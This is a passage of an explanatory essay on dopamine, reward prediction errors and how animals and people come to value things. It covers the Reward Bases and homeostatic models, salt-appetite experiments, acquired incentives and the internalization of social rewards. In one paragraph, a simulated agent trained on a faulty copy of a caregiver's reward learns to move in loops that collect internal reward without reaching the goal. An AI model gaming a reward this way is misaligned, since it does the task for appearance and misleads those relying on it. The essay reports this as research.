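This is a serious worry about the juice experiments, because a monkey that expects juice also gets ready to drink it. But if prediction errors make movements more vigorous, we should expect a link between dopamine and movement on the standard account too. In *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* (Korbisch and Ahmed, 2026), people reached for targets that gave a reward 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the time. They reached faster when they expected more reward. When they learned the result in mid-movement, their hands briefly sped up or slowed down in proportion to the prediction error. The experiment didn't measure dopamine, but it shows that effort and reward prediction errors can rise and fall together.

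The evidence from stimulation is therefore more important, but the results conflict. Mice in experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Rossi and colleagues learned actions that brought them stimulation. Different tasks may partly explain the conflict, because those mice had to act to get stimulation, whereas Bakhurin's mice learned that a stimulus predicted a reward. The strength of stimulation may also matter. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, a review defending the view that these cells mainly drive learning, points out that dopamine affects movement much more when experimenters raise its release above natural levels.

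### Replacing the reward with light

Recent experiments have strengthened the standard account. In a rival causal-learning model called ANCCR, dopamine signals whether a meaningful event has a causal link to a recent one. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the two accounts by training mice to expect a reward after a cue, then adding extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without a cue, the mice licked less in response to the original cue, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different cue came before the extra rewards, neither changed.

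Prediction errors can explain the difference. If water delivered without a cue gives the time between cues a value of 0.4, a cue that predicts a reward of 1 raises the value by only 0.6. If a second cue signals the extra water, that cue gets the value instead, and the time between cues keeps a value of 0. The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) argues that the result supports the standard account, provided that the prediction error depends on what the animal believes about the task.

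*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, June 2026) reports experiments that removed natural reward altogether. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) describes them in full. One odour preceded direct stimulation of dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, on 75% of trials, while no stimulation followed another odour. The experimenters matched the stimulation to each mouse's dopamine response to a drop of water.

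Over days of training, five mice developed all the patterns that Schultz had seen with juice. Dopamine rose at the first odour, dipped when the expected stimulation didn't come, and responded less to stimulation that the odour had predicted. Three control mice, which lacked the light-sensitive protein, showed none of these patterns. In some mice, dopamine changed without any detectable change in movement, which is hard to explain if dopamine reflects only vigour. The effects were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the stimulation may have been too limited, or that natural reward supplies something the stimulation lacked.

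They then looked for the circuit that computes the error. In untrained mice, they stimulated a type of striatal cell whose activity resembles a value estimate. Dopamine cells fired when the stimulation began. Their firing dropped below its resting rate when the stimulation stopped, and settled slightly below that rate while the stimulation stayed constant. The formula also predicts the slight drop during constant stimulation. If the expected value stays at 1 and no reward comes, the error is γ − 1, which is negative whenever γ is below 1.

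Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at 0.53 per second from these responses. At that rate, a reward ten seconds away would count for less than 0.2% of its full value, so this circuit alone can't explain why the commuter spends 25 minutes on a flat tyre. The researchers suggest that cells with different discount factors might combine to produce an animal's overall preference for earlier rewards.

In a further experiment with real water, silencing the nucleus accumbens sharply increased the dopamine response to predicted water but not to unpredicted water. This is what should happen if the region supplies the prediction that the brain subtracts from the reward.

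Kauê Costa, an outside researcher who led the work on neutral cues, told Mesa that he wanted evidence that the stimulation changes an animal's choices as well as its facial movements. Another outside researcher, Vijay Namboodiri, told Mesa that the results did not completely rule out ANCCR, which he had proposed. Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory ran the experiments, does not claim that all reward learning depends on this algorithm, or even on dopamine.

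Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond*, call the original account "probably too simple" but argue that a broader idea of prediction error can meet several of the challenges to it. That also seems the most reasonable reading of the newer experiments. There is strong evidence that reward prediction errors are one of the brain's teaching signals, but the case that a single signal does all the teaching is weak. Most of the direct evidence comes from rodents and monkeys, so applying it to people also depends on how similar human dopamine systems are to those of these animals.

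### Learning and wanting

None of this shows what people want. In Campbell's experiment, the researchers chose what would replace reward, and the circuit learned to predict it. The learning rule works for any r, whether r tracks water, praise or a flash of light. Daw told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain sets a reward's value.

A recording of the father who learns to rock his crying baby might show his dopamine cells firing when the crying stopped and, after a few weeks, firing as soon as the baby began to settle in his arms. This would be good evidence that he learned from a prediction error. But the recording could look the same whether he wanted the baby to be comforted or only wanted his own relief. It also wouldn't show whether he enjoyed the quiet, since wanting and liking can occur separately. We would need a test like the offer of the drug to find out what he wanted.

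## How do hunger, thirst and other evolved drives set what is rewarding?

The learning rule takes the reward r as given. An engineer supplies it for an artificial agent. For animals, the computer scientists Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto proposed an evolutionary explanation. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) cites their work for the view that the reward functions of living things ultimately come from selection over many generations.

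### Why offspring are not the reward

A young mouse that finds food and warmth rewarding starts learning from its first meal. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but if the mouse's only reward were one point for each surviving offspring, it would learn nothing before its first litter. Until then, every reward would be 0 and every value estimate would stay at 0, so eating a seed and sitting in the rain would both produce a prediction error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. The mouse would probably starve before it reproduced.

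Even after having a litter, a mouse would have trouble working out which of its thousands of earlier actions had helped. Selection avoids this problem because it acts across many lives. If mice that enjoy seeds leave more descendants on average, the taste for seeds spreads, even though no mouse learns of the connection. A body also has no way to detect grandchildren, whereas it can detect sugar and cold directly.

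The same reasoning applies to company and novelty. A child who stays close to adults is safer, and a child who explores knows where things are before she needs them. These benefits come late and unpredictably, so a child learns faster if company and novelty are rewarding in themselves.

Psychologists have proposed long lists of innate human motives, such as Abraham Maslow's, which runs from bodily needs and safety to beauty and the fulfilment of one's talents. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, finds empirical support for at least two kinds beyond basic bodily needs. In every culture that researchers have investigated, very young children seek bonding, shared attention and collaboration with adults. Very young children also often pursue novelty and surprise, even when they gain nothing else from it. This is good evidence that these motives are innate, but it is not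 conclusive, because adults have fed even a very young child for months, and she may have learned to seek their company as a result. Rigoli also expects these motives, though innate, to differ in strength between people and to change with experience.

Although one process explains all these rewards, leaving descendants is not a supergoal of the animals themselves. A man who learns that he is infertile still wants to eat. If he had valued eating only as a means to having children, it would have lost its value to him. Hamidi and Deacon add that even evolution has no objective in the usual sense. It requires only that organisms survive long enough to reproduce, and they may do so with any number of different abilities and drives.

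### The salt experiment

Food is more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one, so the reward from the same outcome depends on the state of the body. An experiment on rats shows how quickly learned values can change as that state changes. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that when one metal lever slid briefly into view, a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea always followed. A different lever came before sugar solution. The rats learned to keep away from the salt lever.

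The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation. This state was new to the rats because, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains, laboratory diets contain so much salt that the animals almost never run short. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it. They had not yet tasted the salt water in their new state, and it had tasted disgusting every time before.

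An agent with one fixed reward can't do this. Suppose salt water gives it a reward of −1, and it has learned a value of −1 for the lever. If the reward never changes, the lever's value won't either. If deprivation raises the reward to +2, the agent still has to taste the salt water before the lever's value changes. With a learning rate (α) of 0.1, the first taste raises that value from −1 to −0.7, and it doesn't rise above zero until the fourth taste.

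The same kind of fix works here as for running totals: adding the state of the body to the description of the situation gives a valid reward function. "Salt lever while short of salt" becomes a different situation from "salt lever while well supplied", with its own reward. But an ordinary learner has to experience a situation to learn its value, and the rats had never encountered the lever while short of salt. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Bases* that such a learner might need several rewarding tastes of salt in the deprived state before it approached the lever. The experiment therefore contradicts the simplest version of the learning claim, but not the structure claim.

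One possible explanation is planning. A rat that remembers what follows each lever can anticipate the salt and judge it by its present need. Millidge and colleagues accept that mammals may do this but doubt that it is the full explanation. Fruit flies also adjust their behaviour to their bodily needs, yet they have no cortex, the brain region that researchers usually credit with planning.

### A separate value for each need

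The Reward Bases model is a smaller change to the learning loop. The animal has several rewards, such as one for food, one for water and one for salt. It learns a separate value for each, using a separate prediction error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

Unlike in the feature-specific model of dopamine, each error here has its own reward, rᵢ. When the animal has to act, it adds up the values, weighting each by the current strength of the need:

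V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

The weights m₁, m₂ and so on change with the body's state, but the separate values don't have to. Suppose a rat has learned two values for each lever, one for sodium and one for taste. Normally the rat doesn't need sodium, so the weights are (0, 1). Sodium deprivation changes them to (3, 1).

| | Sodium value | Taste value | Total with weights (0, 1) | Total with weights (3, 1) |
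|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet lever | 0 | +1 | 0 + 1 = +1 | 0 + 1 = +1 |
| Salt lever | +1 | −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 3 − 1 = +2 |

The salt lever goes from worst to best with no further exposure to salt water. It becomes attractive when the weight on sodium exceeds 1 and overtakes the sweet lever when the weight exceeds 2.

Separate values help only when needs shift, as the commuter's separate records did after her pay cut. If the weights never changed, an ordinary agent that learned from the weighted sum would do just as well. The animal must also know in advance which kinds of reward might matter, since it can revalue something overnight, as it does with salt, only if one of its separate rewards tracks it.

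The model also requires the rat to learn about sodium while sodium is useless to it, but other experiments suggest that animals learn less about what they don't need. Fish that first encountered a stimulus while hungry later chose it over an equally palatable alternative much more often than fish that first encountered it while full. In another study, animals were trained to associate a cue with food while they were full. In later tests, their dopamine cells responded to the food and not to the cue, as if they had never learned the connection.

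Millidge and colleagues therefore offer a second version, in which stronger needs speed up learning. This creates a problem for the example in the table, because learning speed depends on the square of the weight. A rat with a weight of 0 on sodium would learn nothing about sodium, so deprivation would have no value to multiply.

Making the weight proportional to the gap between the body's ideal and actual salt levels, as the paper suggests elsewhere, solves the problem. A rat with too much salt would then have a negative weight, say −1. Salt would be unpleasant, but the rat could still learn, because learning depends on the square of the weight, which is 1. This version also needs no fixed dislike of the taste, which is an advantage because the taste itself seems to change. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the nasty taste of seawater becomes rewarding when we are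 short of sodium, just as warmth becomes more rewarding when we are cold.

But not all learned values change instantly. Rigoli describes an experiment by the psychologist Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then let some of the rats eat their fill and gave them all the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When pressing produced food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials. Rigoli thinks they had only eaten this food when hungry, so they had to learn that it was worth little when they were full. The Reward Bases model predicts that they would lose interest at once.

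The results may conflict because Balleine's rats had learned an action that produced food, whereas the salt lever was only a signal, and the rats got the salt water whatever they did. But this can't be a general rule about pressing levers. In another experiment, rats pressed one lever for food pellets and another for sugar, and were then fed as much as they wanted of one of them. On the first trial afterwards, before the rats had received any more of that reward, their dopamine response to its lever was weaker. Dopamine release is not the same as pressing, though, so a change of need might affect one sooner than the other.

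### Nineteen cells from one monkey

If brains work as the model suggests, some dopamine cells should respond more to errors about food and others more to errors about fluid. Millidge and colleagues found only one published experiment, by Armin Lak and colleagues, that could test this in single cells, and they reanalysed its data. A monkey saw pictures that each predicted one of two amounts of banana or one of three amounts of juice. Its earlier choices had shown that it liked the largest helpings of banana and juice best. If all the cells carried one common error, each should therefore have responded strongly to both of the pictures that predicted them.

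Of the experiment's 19 cells, 7 responded differently to value depending on whether the reward was juice or banana. About one would be expected to do so by chance. One cell that tracked the amount of juice fired below its resting rate when the picture signaled the large helping of banana. Cells that responded strongly to the best juice reward did not tend to respond strongly to the best banana reward.

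All 19 cells also responded more to rewards that the monkey liked better, as Lak and colleagues had reported. Most seemed to carry a mixture of the two errors. In a simulation, Millidge and colleagues showed that a network can still learn the separate values correctly from such mixtures, even when its connections from dopamine cells back to the striatum are random. But 19 cells from one animal can't establish how dopamine cells work in general, and the researchers present the result as preliminary. Some support comes from a separate study in which different groups of dopamine cells raised their slow background firing after experimenters put food or water directly into the stomach.

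Dopamine also may not drive the appetite for salt at all. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that dopamine cells responded to the taste of salt according to how much sodium the animal needed, but blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens didn't change salt appetite. The brain could still keep separate values, as the Reward Bases model proposes, but combine them in a different place than the model suggests.

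### Reward as a return to balance

Reward Bases takes the strength of each need as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start instead from homeostasis, the body's regulation of variables such as temperature, water and blood sugar. Each variable has an ideal level, called its set point. They define drive as the distance between the body's present state and all of its set points, and reward as the reduction in that distance.

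In a simple version with two needs, drive is the ordinary straight-line distance, where w is the shortage of water and f is the shortage of food:

D = √(w² + f²)

Suppose a woman comes back from a long walk with a water deficit of 4 and a food deficit of 3. Her drive is √(16 + 9) = 5. A glass of water that reduces the water deficit to 3 lowers her drive to √18, or about 4.24, so the reward is 0.76. The table shows the reward for each successive glass, and what it would be if she were less or more hungry.

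| Water deficit | Reward with food deficit 0 | Reward with food deficit 3 | Reward with food deficit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| From 3 to 2 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| From 2 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| From 1 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| From 0 to 1 too much | −1.00 | −0.16 | −0.06 |

The hungrier a person is, the less a glass of water is worth to her, even if her thirst is the same. Needs compete in this way in animals. A shortage of calcium reduces their appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. The weighted sum in Reward Bases doesn't produce this effect unless the weights interact, because more hunger raises the weight on food without changing the weight on water.

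Drinking also stops being rewarding once the deficit reaches zero, and for someone four glasses short of water, a fifth is a punishment. Thirst is therefore a satiable goal, meaning the agent can have enough. In this simple version of the model, each of the first four glasses is worth the same if the person isn't hungry. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula has two adjustable exponents, which they set so that each glass is worth less than the one before, even for someone with no other needs.

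Ranking lives by their distance from the set points can also put a balanced life first where a weighted sum can't. Of the three lives that scored (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for food and safety, the third is best if both set points are 10, because its distance from them is about 8.5, while the other two are each at a distance of 10.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an animal discounts later rewards, collecting the most reward is the same as minimizing the total discounted deviation from its set points. Without discounting, the equivalence fails. Suppose the woman's drive is 5. If she eats and drinks today, her reward is 5. If she lets her drive rise to 9 today and satisfies it fully tomorrow, her rewards are −4 and then 9, which also total 5. The total depends only on where her drive starts and finishes, however high it rises in between. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the first plan still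 yields 5, but the second yields only −4 + 0.9 × 9 = 4.1. On this account, discounting helps keep an animal alive. It also means that nobody could increase their total reward by going thirsty to enjoy a drink, which is a slight problem for the model because people do skip lunch to enjoy a big dinner.

The model also covers dangers that an animal can't safely learn about by trial and error. An animal can't learn from its own death, but if its drive rises steadily with distance from the set point, each step away is punishing, which warns it before the danger becomes fatal. One simulated agent started 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge and could move one unit either way on each trial. In a million trials, it never went more than 40 units from the set point.

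Animals also act before a deficit appears. In one experiment, animals received a signal before being injected with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day but gradually disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day, experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent rewarded for staying near its set point learned the same response, which a plain thermostat would not learn because it reacts only after the temperature has changed.

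### Tasting water and needing it

An older experiment shows that meeting a bodily need is not always rewarding. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then replaced it with a yellow key, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in the other. Only the group that received water by mouth learned to peck the yellow key, although the water relieved thirst equally well in both. Yet when the experimenters divided the water between the two routes in different proportions, the animals still stopped after the same total amount.

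Keramati and Gutkin explain this by proposing that the animal calculates reward from an estimate, based on taste and smell, of how much a mouthful will reduce its drive, whereas satiety depends on what reaches the body. The estimate lets the animal learn whether an action was worth repeating without waiting for digestion. But the estimate can be wrong. Saccharin is rewarding although it contains no calories, and the same kind of error can lead animals to overeat very palatable food. Reward therefore tracks the body's needs imperfectly, and meeting those needs does not always help an animal leave descendants.

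In the basic homeostatic model, the agent learns one overall value for each action, so Millidge and colleagues object that it too would have to taste the salt water after deprivation before it changed its behaviour. But the objection doesn't apply to another version in the 2014 paper, in which the agent learns what each action will produce and then calculates how much that would reduce its current drive. This agent would approach the salt lever at once if it knew from the start that salt reduces a shortage of salt. The rats seem to have had this kind of knowledge without ever having needed it, and in both models evolution has to supply it.

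### Can a limit be a reward?

Responding to Abel and colleagues, Hamidi and Deacon use homeostasis to question the reward hypothesis. They argue that homeostatic theories such as Keramati and Gutkin's trace reward to feedback systems that regulate several bodily variables "rather than a scalar quantity". But drive and reward are both scalars in Keramati and Gutkin's model, so a scalar reward can reflect several set points. The squirrel in *Reward is Enough*, whose reward is negative hunger, has a satiable goal of this kind with only one variable.

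A stronger argument is that organisms seek enough of what they need rather than the maximum. Hamidi and Deacon quote the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1956 that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not generally optimise. On this view, a drive sets a limit to be met. The woman with the water glasses seems to fit Simon's description because she stops after four, but she is also maximising a number that is highest at the set point.

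The two views predict different behaviour when the future is uncertain. Suppose a squirrel has stored enough nuts to have a 99% chance of getting through the winter without going short, and a 1% chance of ending up with a deficit of 10. Its expected deficit is 0.1. Another hour of gathering would halve the risk, reducing the expected deficit by 0.05. A squirrel that minimises its expected deficit will keep gathering unless the hour's drawbacks outweigh that reduction, while one that is satisfied with a 99% chance will go to sleep.

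A single Markov reward generally can't express the second squirrel's goal. The squirrel's limit applies to a probability, which is an average over many possible winters, so it falls under Skalse and Abate's proof about thresholds, like the father's limit on missed bedtimes. So scalar reward can express a limit on the state of the body, but generally not a limit on the chance of reaching that state.

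Hamidi and Deacon don't settle the empirical question of whether animals have the second kind of limit. Their main support is that programs in evolutionary algorithms can develop complex abilities when they only have to pass a minimal test. This shows what satisficing can achieve, but it isn't evidence about how hunger works in a squirrel. They also suggest that a kind of natural selection inside the brain could produce new reward functions within a single lifetime, but they admit that such mechanisms are hypothetical.

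The homeostatic model doesn't prove that animals have a single scale either. Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points and the two exponents as free parameters, and different values imply different rates of exchange between food and water. For water and temperature, a physiologist can measure the deficit separately and check whether the animal's choices fit. A deficit of company or novelty is much harder to measure, so researchers may have to infer the set points for these from the same behaviour that the set points are supposed to explain.

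## How do people come to want things that evolution did not reward?

Chilli burns the mouth, yet many people find food bland without it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, give spicy food as one example of how widely cultures differ in what they find rewarding. They conclude that people must learn to find many of these things rewarding. Suppose a girl grows up eating her grandmother's spicy lamb stew. At four she cries at the burn, at ten she adds extra chilli, and at sixteen she gives up meat and stops wanting the stew. Hunger works in much the same way at all three ages, so her evolved drives can't explain the changes by themselves.

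Rigoli uses the term "acquired incentive" for an outcome that starts out neutral and that an animal or person learns to want for its own sake. It is hard to establish that someone wants a thing for its own sake. The girl might want chilli only because it comes with the stew, or because eating it pleases her grandmother. One test is to take away those rewards and see whether she still wants the chilli.

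The prediction error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), suggests another test of whether a person who has come to like chilli has a new terminal goal. Here r is the reward she receives now, and V is the future reward she predicts. If chilli appeals to her through V, the appeal will fade if the predicted reward stops coming. She has a new terminal goal only if chilli appeals to her through r, which means that eating it is itself rewarding and the absence of some other reward won't remove the appeal.

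### A cue that outlasts the food

Animals can come to work for a neutral cue that regularly comes before food, an effect psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. Rigoli's main evidence that such a cue can come to be wanted for its own sake is an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. Rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave them sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them ill. When the rats later got a lever that switched on the cue but delivered no sugar water, they pressed it repeatedly. If they had wanted the cue only as a way to get sugar water, they should not have pressed the lever.

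Animals can keep pressing a lever out of habit. *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* reports an experiment on rats that had long pressed a lever for saccharin. Lithium chloride cut the amount of saccharin they drank from 26.9 to 4.3 millilitres, but they kept pressing the saccharin lever in a test without rewards. The rats in Parkinson's experiment had no such habit, because they did not start pressing their lever until after the sugar water had become sickening.

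A more serious objection is that the cue's value may have been out of date. Suppose the cue had a learned value of 1. The illness came with the sugar water and not with the cue, so the simple learning loop did not revise that value. The first press then produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = +0.9, and the rat learns to press even though the cue was never part of its reward function. Rigoli agrees that the rats were using a stored value of this kind, but argues that once an animal treats that value as a reason to seek the cue, regardless of what comes after it, the value has become part of the reward function that guides its decisions.

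The two interpretations differ on what should happen if the cue keeps appearing without food. If the cue's value is a prediction, and the rat corrects its estimate by half of each error, the value falls from 1 to about 0.03 after five appearances. Conditioned reinforcers do lose their effect in this way, which suggests that at least part of their value is a prediction. Rigoli replies that animals that have stopped responding to a cue in one place often respond to it again in another, so the value may persist even when they stop responding. But researchers have yet to test whether this also happens when animals work to obtain a cue.

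An experiment by Rescorla suggests that animals' response to a cue depends less on the value of food when the cue is further removed from the food. Animals learned that a visual cue predicted food and then, in sessions without food, that a tone predicted the visual cue. After the experimenters devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but still responded to the tone. If the tone had been only a means to food, they would be expected to stop responding to it too. Rigoli concludes that the visual cue was partly a means to food, while the tone had a value of its own. But nobody has checked whether animals would work to obtain the tone after such a devaluation. Similarly, rats that had stopped fearing a cue for electric shock still feared a tone that had predicted that cue.

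Two other findings support a distinction between wanting a cue and wanting what it predicts. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that rats kept approaching a cue after sugar was devalued, but did not keep approaching the place where the sugar arrived. Rigoli also describes work by Burke and colleagues, who damaged rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They found that this region mattered when rats sought a cue as a means to food, but not when they sought the cue for its own sake.

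Rigoli thinks acquired incentives may have evolved to make planning easier. A chess player can't work through every continuation to the end of the game, so she aims for intermediate positions that usually lead to a win. Similarly, money usually leads to food and shelter, and a person who simply wants money doesn't have to work out how it will do so each time. But she may go on wanting it when it no longer leads to anything else she wants.

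The girl's taste for chilli could begin in the same way, because the burn always came with fat, salt and a warm kitchen. If a bad batch put her off the stew and she still shook chilli over her eggs, she would resemble Parkinson's rats. But we couldn't conclude that she had a new terminal goal without also knowing whether she still liked chilli after years of eating it on food she didn't enjoy.

### Learning what to want from other people

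Her grandmother's approval could also have taught her to eat chilli. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval can teach with less risk and delay than direct experience. A scolded child learns not to eat a poisonous mushroom without having to taste it, and a farmer's frown corrects a learner's bad technique months before the crop would fail. But a child who avoids the mushroom only as a means of avoiding a scolding may try the mushroom when nobody is watching.

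Suppose the burn is worth −1 to the girl and her grandmother's praise is worth +3. Ignoring the food itself, a hot plate then has a value of 2. When her grandmother moves away, each plate brings only the −1 from the burn. If the girl corrects her estimate of a plate's value by half of each error, the estimate falls to 0.5 after one plate and −0.25 after two, and she stops adding chilli.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose that people avoid this by building an internal copy of the social reward. In their model, the reward at each step is:

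r = rₑ + P·rₛ + (1 − P)·rᵢ

Here rₑ is the reward from the environment, such as the burn, and rₛ is the reward from the caregiver. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent. The internal reward rᵢ is the learner's prediction of what the caregiver would have given. If the girl's prediction is accurate, eating a plate of hot food alone is still worth −1 + 3 = 2.

In simulations of this idea, an agent moved around a small grid with obstacles. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045, and a caregiver gave a reward of 0.4 whenever the agent reached a green square. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. An ordinary RL agent soon stopped reaching the square, because moving now brought only penalties. An agent with an internal copy kept reaching it as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

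The copied reward also helped in new situations. When agents trained with one obstacle faced five, those that kept learning from the internal reward did better than those that had stopped learning, and about as well as those whose caregiver still rewarded them. This makes sense because an agent can often recognise a good outcome in a new place before it knows how to get there. In another simulation, the caregiver rewarded the learner for moving a boulder out of another player's way, and the learner internalised that reward too.

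The copy can also be wrong. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the copy on a twelfth of the data, the agent collected more and more internal reward but reached the square less often. It had learned to move in loops that earned high reward from the faulty copy. A child with too little experience of her grandmother's approval might similarly conclude that the hotter the food, the better, when her grandmother actually liked seeing her eat with the family.

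The internal reward is a better candidate for a new terminal goal than the rats' cue, because it enters the learning rule as the reward, r. The agent trains its copy of the caregiver's rewards only on those she gives, so her absence does not weaken it. But Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built the agent this way, so the simulations show that internalisation would solve the problem but leave open whether children do it. Rigoli cites evidence that people acquire most of their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them, as we would expect if they internalised them. But most adults still live among people who approve of the same things, which could maintain the values without an internal copy.

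People may also acquire goals just by watching others. If the girl sees her brother earn praise for eating chilli, she learns a way to get praise, which she already wanted. Rigoli is more interested in cases where the person she watches gets no reward. In an experiment by Bandura and colleagues, children who had watched someone attack a doll were later more likely to attack it themselves, even though nobody had rewarded the attack. Rigoli suggests that they inferred what the attacker wanted and came to want it too. He calls this imitative incentive learning, and it doesn't require pairing the new goal with an older reward.

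Rigoli's best evidence is a study of children aged three to five. At first, getting a plastic disc for correct answers did not improve their performance. It did after they saw other children receive discs, without seeing what those children had done to earn them. Since the children had never experienced the discs together with any other reward, Rigoli concludes that they had come to want the discs for their own sake.

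That conclusion seems too strong. The children may have guessed that the discs were useful for something, or may have wanted what the others had because it made them feel part of the group. Other evidence is even weaker. In one study, reading about someone trying to earn money made people pursue money harder, but only if they already cared about it. That looks more like triggering an existing goal than learning a new one.

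*Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) applies these ideas to whole societies. Its example is a serf in medieval France, whose lord collected part of the harvest and ran the local court. Punishment for disobedience would make obedience an acquired incentive. Children who saw their parents obey would come to value obedience by imitation. Serfs could also learn from other people's punishments, and from stories such as *Little Red Riding Hood*, which taught shrewdness. A language model may likewise pick up human goals from stories in its training text.

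Conditioned reinforcement and imitation can have opposite effects when a society changes. If the lord lost his court, disobedience would no longer bring punishment, but children would still see their elders obeying. Rigoli and Lennon therefore expect conditioned reinforcement to drive changes in values and imitation to slow them. People are more likely to imitate those who are similar to them, skilled or of high status, so under the theory those people's values should be more likely to spread. The theory is an untested framework, and its list of the serf's values is hypothetical.

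Another question is how people come to value something as abstract as tradition. Rigoli suggests that someone who has learned to value religious services, traditional clothes and deference to parents might infer that these all involve respect for tradition, and then pursue it in new situations. He stresses that this is speculation.

### Goals that people set themselves

The girl may have decided to give up meat without anyone rewarding her for it and without knowing any vegetarians. If reaching a goal is rewarding in itself, that decision can change what she finds rewarding.

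*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) tested whether reaching a goal adds value beyond the points it earns. Fifty people learned about two sets of three symbols. The symbols in each set paid about 14, 50 and 86 points. When only two symbols from a set were available, the middle symbol of one set often appeared with the worst one, which made it the right choice. The middle symbol of the other set often appeared with the best one, which made it the wrong choice.

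The two middle symbols gave the same average reward. But when people later had to choose between them, 76% of their choices went to the one that had more often been the right choice. They also rated it at about 56 out of 100, compared with 39 for the other. The same pattern appeared in a second group and in a control experiment.

To explain it, Molinaro and Collins add a goal signal to the reward:

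reward = ω × goal signal + (1 − ω) × points

The goal signal is 1 if the person chose the best available option and 0 otherwise, and ω is the weight on reaching the goal. The estimated weight was about 0.46, which leaves 0.54 for the points. If we count 50 points as 0.5, a middle symbol is worth 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73 when it is the best available option, and 0.27 when it isn't. A rival theory, that people rescale each payment between the lowest and highest in its set, can't easily explain the preference because both sets had the same range.

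This bonus can lead people to earn less. Molinaro and Collins also reanalysed an experiment in which 800 people learned about pairs of symbols. One symbol was worth 2.5 points on average but was the worse of its pair, while another was worth only 0.75 on average but was the better of its pair. When people later chose between these two, they took the one worth more only 42% of the time.

In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026), people had to learn which of three keys went with each of six images. In some blocks, a correct key earned one point. In others, each trial began with two abstract pictures, one labelled as the goal, and a correct key made the goal picture appear. People learned from the goal pictures even though the pictures had meant nothing to them beforehand.

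People learned less well from goal pictures than from points, even when a block had only one goal picture. Among 54 participants, performance declined as the number of goal pictures in a block rose from one to four, although only one picture mattered on any trial. Molinaro and Collins think this is because holding a goal in mind uses working memory, which people also need to learn the keys.

They propose that people solve this by compression, finding a simple rule that picks out the goal pictures instead of remembering each one. In a second experiment, with 51 participants, the pictures were shapes that varied in form, colour and whether they were filled. In some blocks, one feature was enough to identify the goals. For instance, every filled shape might be a goal. In others, people had to consider all three features together. They learned the keys better when one feature was enough, even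 though they saw each goal picture equally often in both kinds of block. A simple rule can move into long-term memory, which leaves more working memory for the task.

Molinaro and Collins link a drawback of compressing goals to what philosophers call value capture, in which people drift towards a simple measure and lose sight of the richer value behind it. For example, a cook who wants to match her grandmother's stew might reduce that goal to making it just as hot, and so quickly learn to make a stew that is very hot but not very good.

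These experiments weaken the convention that an agent can't change its own reward at will, because a label was enough to turn a meaningless picture into something people could learn from. But the experiments don't show that the picture became a terminal goal. The experimenters chose the goals, and the participants, students earning course credit, may have wanted the pictures only as signs that they were doing well. In another of the experiments, people's preference for pictures that remained goals grew over time, which is closer to an acquired incentive.

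Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, offer a more general account. They start from what they call the reward paradox, which is that an animal gets tastes, sounds and warmth from the world but no reward signal, so it has to work out for itself what each of these is worth. They extend the homeostatic model from the body to goals such as financial security, professional status and moral worth. In their account, people learn set points for these goals, and an outcome is valuable if it brings them closer to their set points overall.

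One of their examples is a hamburger, which is worth less to a committed vegetarian. The girl's stew likewise loses value when she gives up meat. Suppose her hunger is 3 units from its set point and eating the stew would remove it entirely. Before she gives up meat, the stew is worth 3. Afterwards, eating it would also take her 4 units away from her goal of eating no meat, so her total distance from her set points would rise from 3 to 4, and the stew is worth −1. If her hunger were 12 and the stew still removed it all, the stew would be worth 12 − 4 = 8, so in this model severe enough hunger outweighs even a moral goal.

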